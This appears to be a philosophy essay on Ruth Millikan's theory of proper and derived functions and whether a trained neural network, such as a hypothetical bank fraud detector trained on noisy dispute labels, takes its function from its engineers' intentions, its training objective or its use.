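# Millikan's derived proper functions and the intended functions of trained neural networks

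## What does it mean to say a trained network is for something?

In Ruth Millikan's philosophy, a thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do because of its history, whether or not it can do it. Millikan introduced the term in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, and she applies it to hearts and kidneys, animal mating displays, words, customs, and artifacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition of artifacts as objects made intentionally to accomplish some purpose. In Millikan's theory, some things take their function from whatever produced them. A new tool, for example, takes its function from its maker's intention.

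Artificial neural networks do not fit this account neatly. A neural network is a computing system whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers build such a system for a purpose, such as translating text or finding tumours in scans. But an automatic procedure sets the weights, and in a large network the engineers could not say what most of them contribute. It is therefore unclear whether the engineers' purpose is also the network's, and whether that purpose extends to its parts.

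### Purpose and effect

The word "function" has two uses that are easy to confuse, as in "the function of the heart is to pump blood" and "the rock on the desk functions as a paperweight." Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) offers her theory as an account of the first use only. For the second, she points to the philosopher Robert Cummins, who defines a part's function by how it helps to explain what the whole system can do. On this definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, because their rain helps to explain how the water cycle keeps soil moist enough for plants. But clouds have no purpose, and a cloud that produces no rain has not malfunctioned.

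Millikan imagines a defective can opener that will not open a can however hard anyone forces it. It does not function as a can opener, or as anything else in particular, but opening cans is still its function, which is why it is correct to call it a broken can opener. Cummins's definition cannot account for this case, since he holds that whatever functions as a pump must be capable of pumping. On his definition, an object without the capacity also lacks the function, so it cannot count as failing to perform it. The same is true of a diseased heart that cannot pump.

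Millikan argues that resemblance to working can openers cannot explain why a broken one is still a can opener. Driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a wholly new principle may resemble no earlier opener, fail to open anything, and still be a can opener. The fact that typical can openers open cans does not explain why an atypical, useless one belongs to the same category. In some categories, failure may even be typical. Most performances of a mating display could fail to attract a mate, and attracting one would still be what the display is for.

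Defenders of Cummins's approach have two answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). Some hold that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction, and others equate abnormal functioning with statistically unusual functioning. Even if the first answer works in biology, it is hard to accept for artifacts, because makers and buyers need to distinguish a faulty product from one that was never meant to do the job. The mating display remains a problem for the second answer.

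The same distinction applies to software. *Artifact function* can mean the part something plays in a larger system, which *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) illustrates with a spam filter inside an email system. A filter that lets all spam through no longer plays that part, but its owner will say that it is failing at its job, meaning the purpose it is supposed to serve.

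Saying what a thing is "supposed to" do, in this sense, states a fact about the thing and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. A letter bomb has a function in this sense, and it malfunctions if it fails to explode, even though the failure is a good outcome.

### How training sets the weights

In older artificial intelligence, a program's parts reflected its maker's purposes fairly directly. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, responded to English instructions about toy blocks by following rules he had written by hand, so one could ask him what a given rule was for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) contrasts such systems with neural networks, where training adjusts the weights gradually and automatically until the network succeeds at its task. Because nobody writes the individual weights, nobody can explain what a given weight is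 for in the way Winograd could explain a rule.

A model with a single weight is enough to show how the adjustment works. The model multiplies its input x by the weight w to give an output y:

y = wx

Let the weight start at 1, and let the training data consist of one example, with input 2 and target 6. The model's output is 2, which is too low. A loss function is the formula that scores how far outputs are from targets. Here it is the squared error:

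loss = (wx − target)² = (2 − 6)² = 16

The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights to lower the loss. The usual kind is gradient descent, which starts by calculating the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes:

gradient = 2x(wx − target) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The minus sign means that a slightly larger weight would give a smaller loss. The optimizer moves the weight in that direction, by an amount equal to the size of the gradient times a number called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05:

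new w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output is now 3.6, and the squared error is (3.6 − 6)² = 5.76. A second step raises the weight to 2.28 and reduces the squared error to about 2.07. Further steps bring the weight arbitrarily close to 3, where the output would be exactly 6.

People chose the form of the model, the example, the squared error and the learning rate, but nobody chose the value 1.8. The calculation also doesn't depend on why the target is 6. If a clerk had typed 6 when the right answer was 5, the optimizer would still have moved the weight towards 3.

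Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through this process on a much larger scale. GPT-3, an early one, has more than 100 billion weights. In the first phase of training, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the model receives the beginning of an existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word-piece. Gradient descent then changes the weights so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. Given Tolstoy's "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", for example, the model ends up assigning a higher probability to "way". In a second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely.

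### An invented case: the bank's fraud detector

Suppose a bank wants a network that flags fraudulent payments. Its engineers collect 10,000 past payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. They have no list of the frauds, so they train the network on labels that mark a payment as fraud if a customer disputed it. Customers disputed 120 payments. Of these, 90 are fraudulent, and the other 30 are honest payments disputed by mistake, perhaps because the customers did not recognise a shop's name on their statement. Customers did not dispute the remaining 10 frauds, so these are not labelled as fraud.

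| | Marked as fraud | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 30 | 9,870 | 9,900 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

The engineers intend the network to flag frauds and leave honest payments alone. The loss function, however, compares the network's outputs with the labels, just as the squared error above compared an output with the number 6. If the network flagged exactly the 100 frauds, it would disagree with the labels on 40 payments, and each disagreement would add to its loss. It would match the labels perfectly if it flagged exactly the 120 marked payments, but it would then stop 30 honest payments and let 10 frauds through.

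These two imaginary networks treat 9,960 of the 10,000 payments alike, so their overall accuracy would barely differ. If the bank also took its test labels from customers' disputes, the network that repeats the customers' mistakes would score higher. Whether training would produce that network depends on the 30 mistaken disputes. If they have nothing in common, the network may learn little from them. If many of them involve the same sort of shop, it can learn to flag payments to that sort of shop.

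### Where the function might come from

Suppose the trained network flags an honest payment much like the 30 in the training data. The network clearly has this effect, but we still have to ask what it is for and what gives it that function.

- The function may come from the engineers' intention, in which case the network is for flagging fraud because that is what they built it to do.
- It may come from training, as Goldstein and Levinstein hold when they tie the function of a particular configuration of weights to its role in minimizing the loss.
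- It may come from both, so that one network has an intended function and a training-based function, which can differ.
- Or it may come from deployment, in which case the network is for whatever people put it to work on, whatever its training history.

The first answer can draw on *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), which traces an unbroken chain of human choices from the objective that engineers set to every output of the trained system. But that work is about accountability, and people can be accountable for effects that are not part of a thing's function. For example, a factory's owners are responsible for its smoke even though the factory's purpose is not to make smoke.

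For the fourth answer, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it. The manufacturer also adapted the product for play by adding colours and moulds. The example therefore supports the claim that use and redevelopment together can replace an old function more strongly than it supports the claim that use alone can.

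Researchers who work directly on this question have not settled it. *Functions and Representations in AI Systems* is the Pioneer Centre for AI's Danish research programme of philosophers and computer scientists. Its research questions include how a whole system's tasks relate to its training objectives, and what part the intentions of users and designers play in shaping the functions of components.

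The answer determines what counts as an error. If the network is for flagging fraud, its flag on the honest payment is an error. If it is for matching the labels, the same flag may be a success, and the customers and the engineers who relied on them made the mistake. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) allows for this kind of gap, noting that an artefact can malfunction relative to intention while still operating according to its actual structure. On either view, the bank will want fewer such flags.

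The answer also affects what the network's internal states represent, at least if one accepts teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. The attraction of these theories is that they allow for mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. On a teleosemantic theory, her belief can be about cats, and therefore false, because what it is about depends on what the belief, or the system that produces or uses it, is supposed to do. If a belief were simply about whatever causes it, hers would be about cats or small foxes, and she would be right. Now suppose that a unit inside the bank's network becomes active whenever the network is about to flag a payment. The unit may represent fraud, in which case it misrepresents the honest payment, or it may represent the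 sort of payment that customers dispute, in which case it is accurate. Its activity is the same either way, so on a teleosemantic theory, measuring that activity alone could not settle which it represents.

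## How does Millikan derive a thing's function from its producer?

The engineers' purpose can become the network's own only if there is some way for a function to pass from a producer to its product. Millikan worked out such a way in the first two chapters of her 1984 book and condensed it into a two-part definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. Millikan calls the short version rough, but she thinks that meeting one of its two conditions is necessary for having a proper function, and close to sufficient. Slightly simplified, an item A has F as a proper function if one of these clauses is true of it:

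- **Copying clause.** A is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy. Those items did F, partly because of the properties that A shares with them through copying, and A exists because they did F.
- **Production clause.** A is the product of an earlier device. In its circumstances that device had F as a proper function, and such a device normally brings F about, in those circumstances, by producing something like A.

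The copying clause gives a thing direct proper functions, and the production clause gives it derived ones. The definition is recursive because the production clause itself uses the term "proper function". To apply that clause, one must already know the producer's function, which may itself derive from the producer's own producer. The chain has to end with something whose function is direct, so on Millikan's theory every function ultimately depends on a history of copying.

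### Copying and direct functions

Pumping blood is a direct function of the human heart. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped people survive and have children, and that is part of why hearts exist today. Hearts have always made a thumping noise too, but the noise does not help explain why hearts still exist, so making it is not a function. The clause also requires that the earlier items did F partly because of properties that the later ones share through copying. If a man survived a war because a scar on his heart kept him out of the army, his descendants' hearts would exist partly because of that scar. But they would not have inherited the scar, so keeping people out of armies would not be a function of their hearts.

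The 1984 book explains copying, or "reproduction", by causal dependence. B is a reproduction of A in some respect if B resembles A in that respect because of A, and would have been correspondingly different if A had been different. A photocopy reproduces the words on a page, since different words on the page would have led to different words on the copy. Items that owe their shared features to repeated copying from the same model form a reproductively established family.

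A child's heart is not a copy of a parent's, since altering a woman's heart does not alter the hearts of children she has later. Children do receive copies of their parents' genes, and those genes have the function of building hearts. Hearts therefore belong to a higher-order family, which is a group of similar items that members of another family have the function of producing. As Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, an item can have a direct function only if it belongs to a first-order or higher-order family and selection favoured its ancestors in that family for some effect.

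Without the reference to selection, the theory would give functions to clouds and rain. Each stage of a repeating cycle helps to bring about the next round, so today's rain exists partly because earlier rain filled the lakes from which water evaporated. Millikan's *Biofunctions* (2002) therefore requires that a lineage survived because of a correlation between a trait and its effect. A correlation needs cases without the trait for comparison. These were typically actual competitors, such as animals with weaker hearts, that left fewer descendants.

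A malformed item keeps its direct function. A deaf ear is still for hearing, because it comes from the same lineage as ears that hear. Most biological items also have a series of functions, each of which helps bring about the next. The heart pumps, which moves the blood, which supplies the organs with oxygen. Millikan thinks there is never one function that is *the* function of a biological device.

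### Functions that depend on circumstances

Some devices do something different on each occasion but always do the same thing under a more general description. Millikan's example is an adding machine. Given 7 and 3 it returns 10, and given 59 and 79 it returns 138, but each time it returns the sum. She holds that the right description of a function is the most general one that fits how the device works. If fruit flies evolve thicker skins under heat stress, and a thick skin keeps out cold on the same principle, the skin's function is insulation, not just protection from heat. An adding machine that looked up every answer in a huge stored table would be different because no general principle would explain how it got its answers right.

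The adding machine illustrates a relational function, which is a function to make or do something that has a specific relation to something else. Millikan's standard biological example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. Its direct function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. (Colour change may also signal to other chameleons, as Roloff notes, but the example assumes that it is for camouflage.) The mechanism changes only the skin, not the background.

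When the chameleon sits on a brown log, the log is what Millikan calls the adaptor, the thing to which the mechanism has to fit its product. Given the log, the mechanism has the adapted function of turning the skin brown. This function lapses when the chameleon moves to a green leaf. The brown colour that the mechanism gives the skin is an adapted device. The term applies only to the brown of this skin, which this mechanism produced in these circumstances, and not to brown in general or to the brown of the log.

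The skin colour has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators. If the log has unusual markings, the skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. That pattern still has a derived function, because the mechanism that made it has the function of hiding the chameleon and does so by making patterns. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, stress that a mental representation can likewise have a proper function even if it is unique and newly learned.

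Learning works in the same way. Millikan describes a young sea otter, which learns to eat whatever its mother eats. The learning mechanism produces an internal state whose derived function is to make the young otter collect and eat the same food as its mother, such as sea urchins or abalone. A mechanism's product can itself produce something else, so chains of production can be long. Millikan includes among their products human purposes and the artifacts people make in accordance with them.

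She does not think that any of these cases creates an extra function. "Turn the skin brown" describes the original function, "match the background", for a brown background.

### What passes from producer to product

A producer usually has many functions, and its product does not get all of them. In the 1984 book, as Roloff quotes it, the derived functions of an adapted device are those functions of its producer that "lie beyond" the production of the device. The chameleon's pigment mechanism, for example, has the functions of making a brown pattern and thereby hiding the chameleon, and the pattern gets only the second.

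Roloff spells this out as three requirements. Let F1 be the producer's function of making the product, and let F2 be some other effect. The product has F2 as a derived function if and only if:

1. the producer has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
2. the producer performs F2 by first performing F1, so that F2 is a later step in the same series;
3. the producer made the product in a way that at least approximates the normal way of performing F1.

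The functions must form a series, which excludes functions that a device performs on separate occasions or side by side. A waterfowl's feathers keep it warm and trap air that keeps it afloat, but keeping warm is not a step towards floating. Blood carries oxygen and hormones at the same time. If the chameleon's pigment cells also had the function of releasing a substance that heals wounds, the brown pattern would not inherit that function, because the cells would not heal wounds by making the pattern.

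It follows that a product gets no derived function from a producer whose job ends once the product exists, however reliably the producer does that job. This applies to any producer, whether it is an organ, a person or an optimizer.

A honeybee's dance shows how the condition works over several steps. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and in most species the angle of the dance corresponds to the angle between the sun and the nectar as seen from the hive. Suppose the nectar lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun, and the corresponding dance is 40 degrees to the right of vertical. If the sun is due south, the watching bees should fly 40 degrees west of south.

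| Function of the mechanism that produces dances | On this occasion | Does the dance inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make a dance whose angle corresponds to the direction of the nectar | Make a dance at 40 degrees to the right of vertical | No, because this is the making of the dance |
| Send other bees towards the nectar | Send them 40 degrees west of south | Yes |
| Bring nectar to the hive | Bring nectar to the hive | Yes |

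Getting the angle right is part of making the dance, so it is a function of the mechanism that produces the dance, not of the dance itself. The dance's functions begin with its effects on the other bees. Similarly, matching the skin to the log is the pigment mechanism's function, while the mechanism and the pattern it produces share the function of hiding the chameleon.

### Normal conditions and faulty producers

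A pattern that does not match the log will hide the chameleon only by luck, but matching the log is not one of the pattern's functions. In *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, Kingsbury describes the match as a normal condition for the pattern to perform its function.

Millikan defines normal conditions for mice historically, as the conditions mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them to survive. Such conditions can be rare. Most wild seeds land on infertile ground, but fertile ground is normal for seeds in her sense, because the seeds that reproduced landed on it. She rejects the idea that normal conditions are average conditions. If someone threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and Amos's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. Normal conditions can't be ideal conditions either,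 because the ideal world for Amos has no cats in it, and his water contains a drug that stops his cells from ageing. Defining them as the conditions in which a thing works properly would be circular, since working properly just means doing what the thing is supposed to do.

According to Kingsbury, the normal conditions are those that must be mentioned in the least detailed complete explanation of how things of a certain type have performed their function, in as many past cases as possible. For the heart, this explanation mentions its structure, the blood vessels connected to it and the electrical impulses that stimulate it, but not the source of those impulses. An adapted device may be the first of its exact type, so its explanation is a general account of how the producer makes things that fit their adaptors.

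A thing can perform its function in abnormal conditions. In Kingsbury's example, someone sees a bright green chameleon on a brown log, takes pity on it and moves it to a matching patch of grass. The pigment mechanism helped the chameleon avoid predators, but only because it failed to match the log, which is not how such mechanisms have worked in the past. A thing can also fail without being defective, like a coffee machine with no coffee in it.

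If a defective pigment mechanism turns a chameleon's skin green on a brown log, the green pattern cannot hide the chameleon there. Hiding it is still the pattern's derived function, because the mechanism has that function and normally performs it by making patterns. Under the production clause, a product's derived function is therefore the effect that its producer was supposed to bring about by making it, even if that particular product cannot bring it about.

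If the process goes wrong badly enough, its product has no derived function. A brown burn mark on the chameleon's skin has none, even if it happens to match the log, because the pigment mechanism did not make it. The defective green pattern does have one, because the process that made it is close enough to the normal process. The 1984 book does not define how close is close enough, so some cases in between have no clear answer. Millikan accepts this and attributes the vagueness to partial failure in the producer. Roloff argues that the theory needs this latitude to allow for false beliefs, because if every belief had to come from a fully normal process, every belief would be true.

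### Functions that conflict

An item can have a direct function and a derived function that require different things. On Millikan's account, bee dances as a kind have a direct relational function, because selection favoured them for making other bees fly in a direction that corresponds to the dance's form. A particular dance also has a derived function, which comes from the mechanism that produced it and the location of the nectar. Both functions require the bees to fly in the same direction if the mechanism works normally, but they may require different directions if it malfunctions.

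But a bee that finds nectar 60 degrees to the right of the sun might, because of a defect, dance at 40 degrees. The sun is still due south. Given its form, the dance has the function of sending the other bees 40 degrees west of south. Given its producer and the location of the nectar, it also has the function of sending them 60 degrees west of south. It cannot do both. If the watching bees respond normally, they fly 40 degrees west of south and miss the nectar, so the dance performs the first function but not the second.

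Roloff says Millikan's theory can account for conflicts between functions. But the 1989 definition does not rank functions, so neither of the dance's functions cancels the other. Someone who says the dance malfunctioned has to specify which function it failed to perform.

### A theoretical definition

Millikan's definition of function is meant to be theoretical, like the statement that water is H₂O. Some philosophers have objected to definitions of function that mention natural selection, since William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that this would count against her only if she were trying to describe what people have in mind when they use the word. People could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of, and she thinks they can likewise recognise purposes without knowing that a certain kind of history lies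 behind them.

A theoretical definition is tested differently from a dictionary definition. Ryder and colleagues say the test is how much can be explained by Millikan's account of mind and language, which relies on the definition. In *Biofunctions* she is willing to call the definition stipulative, and she describes arguments over the one correct analysis of "function" as pointless. This protects her from many counterexamples, but it also means that showing something has a proper function does not by itself settle what people mean when they say what it is for.

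The best-known counterexample is an exact double of a living person, formed by chance from scattered molecules. The double's heart pumps blood, but it was not copied from anything, and no device with a function produced it. On Millikan's definition, the heart has no proper function, and when the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. No part of the double can be defective either, because the double has no history to set a standard.

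Theories based on present capacities, such as Cummins's, avoid this result, since the double has all the capacities of the original. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold. It has the features that usually indicate a purpose, just as red litmus paper usually indicates an acid, but having a purpose does not consist in having those features. She adds that in the actual world, nothing nearly so complex has ever come about without the right kind of history.

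This is a good answer to the charge that she has misdescribed ordinary usage. It is less satisfying if the double falls ill, because a doctor would want to say that its heart is failing. Millikan can say that the heart is losing its capacity to pump and that the double will die, but she cannot say that the heart is failing to do what it is supposed to do.

### Can new things have functions?

The double is imaginary, but people and animals do acquire new traits, habits and ideas during their lives. According to the philosopher Justin Garson, whom Roloff quotes, theories like Millikan's may explain how a frog can represent flies but not how anyone can represent microwave ovens or celebrities, since no mechanism evolved to respond to such things. Garson grants that derived functions could explain much of this, but he finds them a cumbersome addition to the core theory. He and David Papineau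 defend a broader theory, on which a thing can get a function by outlasting its competitors as well as through copying. If the brain keeps some synapses (connections between nerve cells) and loses others because of what they do, the surviving synapses acquire functions even though they are not copies of anything.

Roloff replies that derived functions are already part of the core theory. Any theory based on selection has to allow for relational functions, and derived functions are just relational functions described for a particular case. Another philosopher, Capraru, complains that direct and derived functions have different grounds. The same point answers this complaint, because both kinds of function rest on the same history of selection.

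To show how this covers new ideas, Roloff supposes that people have an evolved mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they come across. Someone who hears about democracy for the first time forms a concept of it, and that concept has the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies. Garson had objected that derived functions are too limited for this, because a bee can vary its dance to indicate a new place but never to indicate communism. Roloff replies that this is a limit on bee dances, and that other mechanisms can have far more flexible functions. The reply depends on people having a concept-forming mechanism with such a general function, which Roloff finds plausible but does not try to prove.

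A trait that arises through a chance mutation still has no function at first, because it has no ancestors that selection favoured for its effect, and no device had the function of producing it. Roloff accepts this and points out that the same is true on Garson's theory.

Garson and Papineau also describe a learned function that, they argue, cannot be a derived function. Normally, when behaviour leads to a biological reward, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the synapses that produced the behaviour. Alcohol, nicotine and amphetamines cause dopamine release without such a reward, and the strengthened synapses then make the person seek the drug. Garson and Papineau hold that these synapses have the function of getting the drug, but that the function is not derived because the learning system is not working normally. Roloff answers that the process is close enough to normal for the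 synapses to have derived functions, because the dopamine strengthens them in the normal way and only the cause of its release is abnormal.

This answer shows that the synapses can have some derived function, but not that they have the one Garson and Papineau describe. If the learning system strengthens synapses in order to repeat behaviour that brings biological rewards, then the function beyond the strengthening is to bring such rewards. Synapses that lead someone to a drug and to no such reward would then be failing at their derived function, although they succeed on Garson and Papineau's theory. Roloff opposes their broader theory in other work, but does not offer this reply as a reason to reject it. Roloff treats whether something has a function from its own persistence and whether it has one from its producer as separate questions.

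## Is a maker's intention enough to give an artifact a function?

Natural selection gave the chameleon's pigment mechanism the function from which its patterns derive theirs. A toolmaker is a more complicated case because an intention guides the work, and nobody inherits an intention to build a particular can opener. The can opener can derive its function from that intention only if the intention has a proper function too. Millikan holds that explicit purposes and intentions have proper functions that coincide with their contents, which *In Defense of Proper Functions* reports as a result of her 1984 book. On this view, an intention to get cans open has the function of getting cans open.

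### From intention to tool

Suppose that Ana, who is tired of attacking tins with a knife, designs and builds a can opener. Applied to her, Millikan's argument goes as follows:

1. People have evolved mechanisms for forming intentions and acting on them. Selection favoured these mechanisms because fulfilled intentions often helped people to survive and have children. The mechanisms therefore have a relational function, which is to bring about whatever the person intends.
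2. These mechanisms produced Ana's intention that her device should open cans. The intention derives from them the function of getting itself fulfilled, so its function is to get cans open.
3. An intention like Ana's normally gets fulfilled by guiding its owner to make an object that then does the job.
4. Under the production clause, the object that Ana makes therefore has the derived function of opening cans.

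Much depends on the claim about evolved mechanisms. That claim can be true even if most intentions fail, as long as people's intentions succeeded often enough, and usefully enough, to help explain why people still form them.

The argument is most useful for a device that is new and has never worked. Millikan's example is a train brake that Christopher Robin, the boy in A. A. Milne's children's books, has made out of a "string sort of thing". He calls it a very good brake that hasn't worked yet. Millikan points out that the joke lies in "very good", since calling the thing a brake isn't odd. No earlier string brake stopped a train, so this one has no function under the copying clause. It can't stop a train either, so stopping trains isn't its function on Cummins's definition. But Christopher Robin made it to stop the train, so that is its derived function, which the brake is failing to perform.

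A can opener from a factory has a second source of function. Its makers copied the design from earlier can openers, which people went on making partly because they opened cans, so opening cans is also its direct function. The two functions usually agree, but they can differ. *Doing Things with Things*, a collection of essays on everyday objects, lists percussion among the uses of spoons. If a metalworker copies an ordinary spoon to make a pair for a folk musician, the new spoons' direct function is to carry food to the mouth, because that is why people kept copying spoons, but their derived function is to make music. If they sound terrible, they malfunction as instruments even though people could eat with them.

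### Preston on designers and users

The philosopher Beth Preston denies that a designer's intention can give an object a proper function. In *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998) she defended a pluralist theory with two kinds of function. An object's proper functions come from a history of use and copying, as in Millikan's copying clause. Its system functions, which are Cummins's functions under a new name, depend on what the object can do now and not on what its designer intended. On this theory, stirring is a proper function of spoons, while opening cocoa tins is only a system function.

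In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki (2023) describes how Preston developed this view in a 2013 book. Preston's main argument is that designers and users are on a par. Someone who opens a cocoa tin with a spoon also intends the spoon to do something. If a designer's intention could give an object a proper function without any history of copying, a user's intention should be able to as well. Each passing use would then create a new proper function, and we could no longer distinguish what a spoon is for from what someone happens to do with it. To avoid this, anyone who thinks intentions are enough has to find a real difference between designers' intentions and users', and Preston argues that nobody has found one. She adds that much of what we call design is a new use of something that already exists.

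This argument reflects Preston's broader view of how people act. She opposes what she calls the centralized control model, in which a designer first works out a complete plan and somebody then carries it out. She thinks plans are always incomplete, people improvise throughout, and they mostly act together. A factory-made can opener, for instance, may owe as much to improvisation in the workshop as to what the designer had in mind.

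Preston therefore treats a new prototype the same way as a new use. If it works, it has a system function. If people then copy it because it works, the copies eventually acquire a proper function. If it doesn't work, it has no function of either kind. On her theory, Christopher Robin's brake isn't for anything, so it can't be failing. She recognises that many people think otherwise and advises them to disregard that intuition.

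Koslicki objects that, on Preston's theory, we cannot say what kind of object a failed prototype is. If the first can opener does not open cans, it has no function, and there is no established practice of using such things. Preston also rules out appealing to the inventor's intention, so it is hard to see why we should classify the object as a can opener, or as any other kind of artifact.

Preston could reply that the defective prototype is just a piece of metal with which an inventor is trying to make a can opener, so only the inventor has failed. This position is consistent, but it implies that if a factory later makes a can opener with exactly the same defect, only the factory's opener is malfunctioning.

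### Millikan's reply

Millikan answered Preston in *Wings, Spoons, Pills, and Quills* (1999) and reused parts of that article in *Biofunctions*. There Millikan lists Preston's article among works that overlooked or misunderstood relational, adapted and derived functions. Preston grounds an object's function in either its own history of copying or its present capacities. A failed prototype has neither, but it does have a producer with a history.

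As with the chameleon, the derived function is an existing function applied to a particular case. Perhaps no object has ever had the job "stop the train with this string", but the mechanisms behind Christopher Robin's intentions have always had the job of bringing about what people intend, and on this occasion that means stopping the train. The copying clause would require a history of earlier brakes, but here the relevant history is that of generations of people who carried out their intentions.

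In *Biofunctions*, Millikan also says that neither the brown of a chameleon's skin nor the brown of its background has a proper function by itself; only the relation between them does. If the same holds for artifacts, Christopher Robin's piece of string has a function only in relation to his intention. Preston could say that this was her point all along, and that the standard belongs to the boy, not the string. However, the proper functions she accepts are relational too. A broken corkscrew by itself is just a bent piece of metal, and it counts as a corkscrew that fails to work because of its relation to earlier corkscrews. If a relation to ancestors can give an object a function, it takes a further reason to deny that a relation to a maker can.

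The production clause supplies the difference between designers and users that Preston says is missing, because a person who opens a cocoa tin with a spoon did not produce the spoon. The person's intention produced a hand movement, which has the derived function of opening the tin. Millikan assigns functions to activities as well as artifacts when people produce them in accordance with their purposes, so the user's intention gives a function to the action but not to the spoon.

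Preston is right that there is no sharp line between design and use. If the user files the spoon's edge so that it fits under lids, the user has produced the filed edge, and that edge has the derived function of opening tins. But the distinction is still meaningful despite such borderline cases, and the ordinary user of an unaltered spoon is not one of them.

### Eaton's case for selection

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, agrees with Preston that makers' intentions do not determine functions. Eaton starts with a Martian archaeologist who visits Earth after an explosion has destroyed almost everything and finds two objects that are physically almost identical. She cannot work out what they are for from their physical properties, however closely she examines them. Eaton gives three reasons why it is wrong to say, as most people would, that she needs to know what their makers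 had in mind.

One objection is that nobody has explained how a purpose could get from a maker's mind into an object. Eaton writes that makers shape materials with a goal in mind, but that it would take "magic or something like it" to deposit the goal in the material. This would be a good objection to a theory on which the finished object contains the purpose, but Millikan's theory does not require that. A derived function is a fact about where an object came from, like the fact that a banknote is a forgery. If a forger and the national mint made notes that were indistinguishable under a microscope, only the mint's would be genuine, and this would not require magic. Eaton's own theory has to allow for facts of this kind, since she holds that history determines what the archaeologist's two objects are for. Her chapter relies on Millikan's account of copying and does not discuss derived functions.

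Her second reason is that accidents play a large part in invention. Frank Epperson discovered the popsicle when he left a fruit drink outside overnight with a stick in it, and synthetic dye came from a failed attempt to make a treatment for malaria. In both cases people noticed a useful result and then reproduced it. Epperson's first popsicle had no intended function, since he never meant to make one, and on Millikan's theory it had no derived function either. The popsicles he made afterwards had both. If the chemist's work came close enough to the normal way of making a drug, the theory implies that the first batch of dye was a malaria drug that didn't work and that only later batches were for colouring cloth, which seems reasonable.

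Eaton's third reason is that functions change in ways that makers neither foresee nor want. Thomas Edison thought of his 1877 phonograph as a machine for taking dictation, recording the last words of the dying and making talking books for the blind. Music was almost an afterthought, but phonographs soon became machines for playing it. Koslicki discusses a similar story, in which Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone to be a hearing aid and its users turned it into a device for talking over long distances. She considers the suggestion that the telephone gained a second function, but objects that telephones and hearing aids would then belong to the same kind, with hearing aids closer to what Bell intended.

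These cases are a problem for the view that an inventor's intention determines the function of every later object of the same type, but not for Millikan's account, in which a derived function comes from the producer of the particular object. Bell's intention could give the devices he built the function of hearing aids, but it gives no derived function to a telephone that somebody else built fifty years later for long-distance calls. That telephone derives its function from its own makers, and if people had kept copying telephones because they carried conversations over long distances, it also has a direct function.

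Eaton proposes that functions come from selection rather than intention. On her account, a trait has the function of doing something if people or nature selected it because earlier traits of that kind did the same thing. She models this on animal breeding. Breeders gave the basset hound long ears because the ears trap scent near the ground, which helps the dog track small game. American owners stopped hunting with bassets long ago, and breeders now keep the ears long because people find them cute, so the ears have a new function although their shape is the same. Eaton thinks that tools develop similarly. The table fork developed from a two-pronged carving fork, gaining tines as people kept the versions that were better at carrying food to the mouth.

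This theory explains how functions can change and how a broken fork can still be for eating with. It also explains why common uses need not be functions. According to a survey that Eaton cites, people use only one paper clip in ten to hold papers together, but that is still the function of paper clips.

The theory does less well with the first object of a kind. Eaton argues that even the most original inventions modify earlier things. Before Edison, a French inventor had built a device that recorded sound but could not play it back, and another had built a machine that did both. But this only moves the problem to an earlier machine. Whichever device first played back sound, no earlier device had done so, so nobody could have selected it because its predecessors did.

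Eaton's remark about repair also counts against her here. The philosopher Christopher Boorse holds that a broken artifact has no function until somebody repairs it. Eaton asks what "repair" could mean, if not restoring the object's ability to function properly. Ana's can opener might jam on its first day and take her a week to get working. If it had no function during that week, it is just as unclear what she was trying to fix.

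### Griffiths and selection in the designer's mind

Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, offers a selection theory that does cover first attempts. He first explains why we can't simply equate an artifact's function with its intended use. A car's intended use is transport, but nearly every detail of the car also has a function. If a part's function were whatever it contributes to transport, accidental contributions would count as functions. If it were whatever somebody intended the part to contribute, a feature that nobody understood could have no function, but Griffiths thinks some such features have one.

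Griffiths describes toolmakers who try out different shapes over many generations. One shape balances the tool better than the others, so it works better and people copy it more often, but nobody ever realises why. Because balancing the tool explains why the shape became standard, Griffiths concludes that balancing the tool is the shape's function. Millikan's copying clause gives the same result. An artifact, or a feature of one, can therefore have a function that its maker never intended.

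On Griffiths's theory, an effect of a feature is one of its functions if we have to mention that effect to explain, in terms of selection, why things with the feature exist in their present proportion. Selection favours the artifacts that people are most likely to reproduce. An artifact's intended use matters only because people tend to reproduce artifacts that serve that use well.

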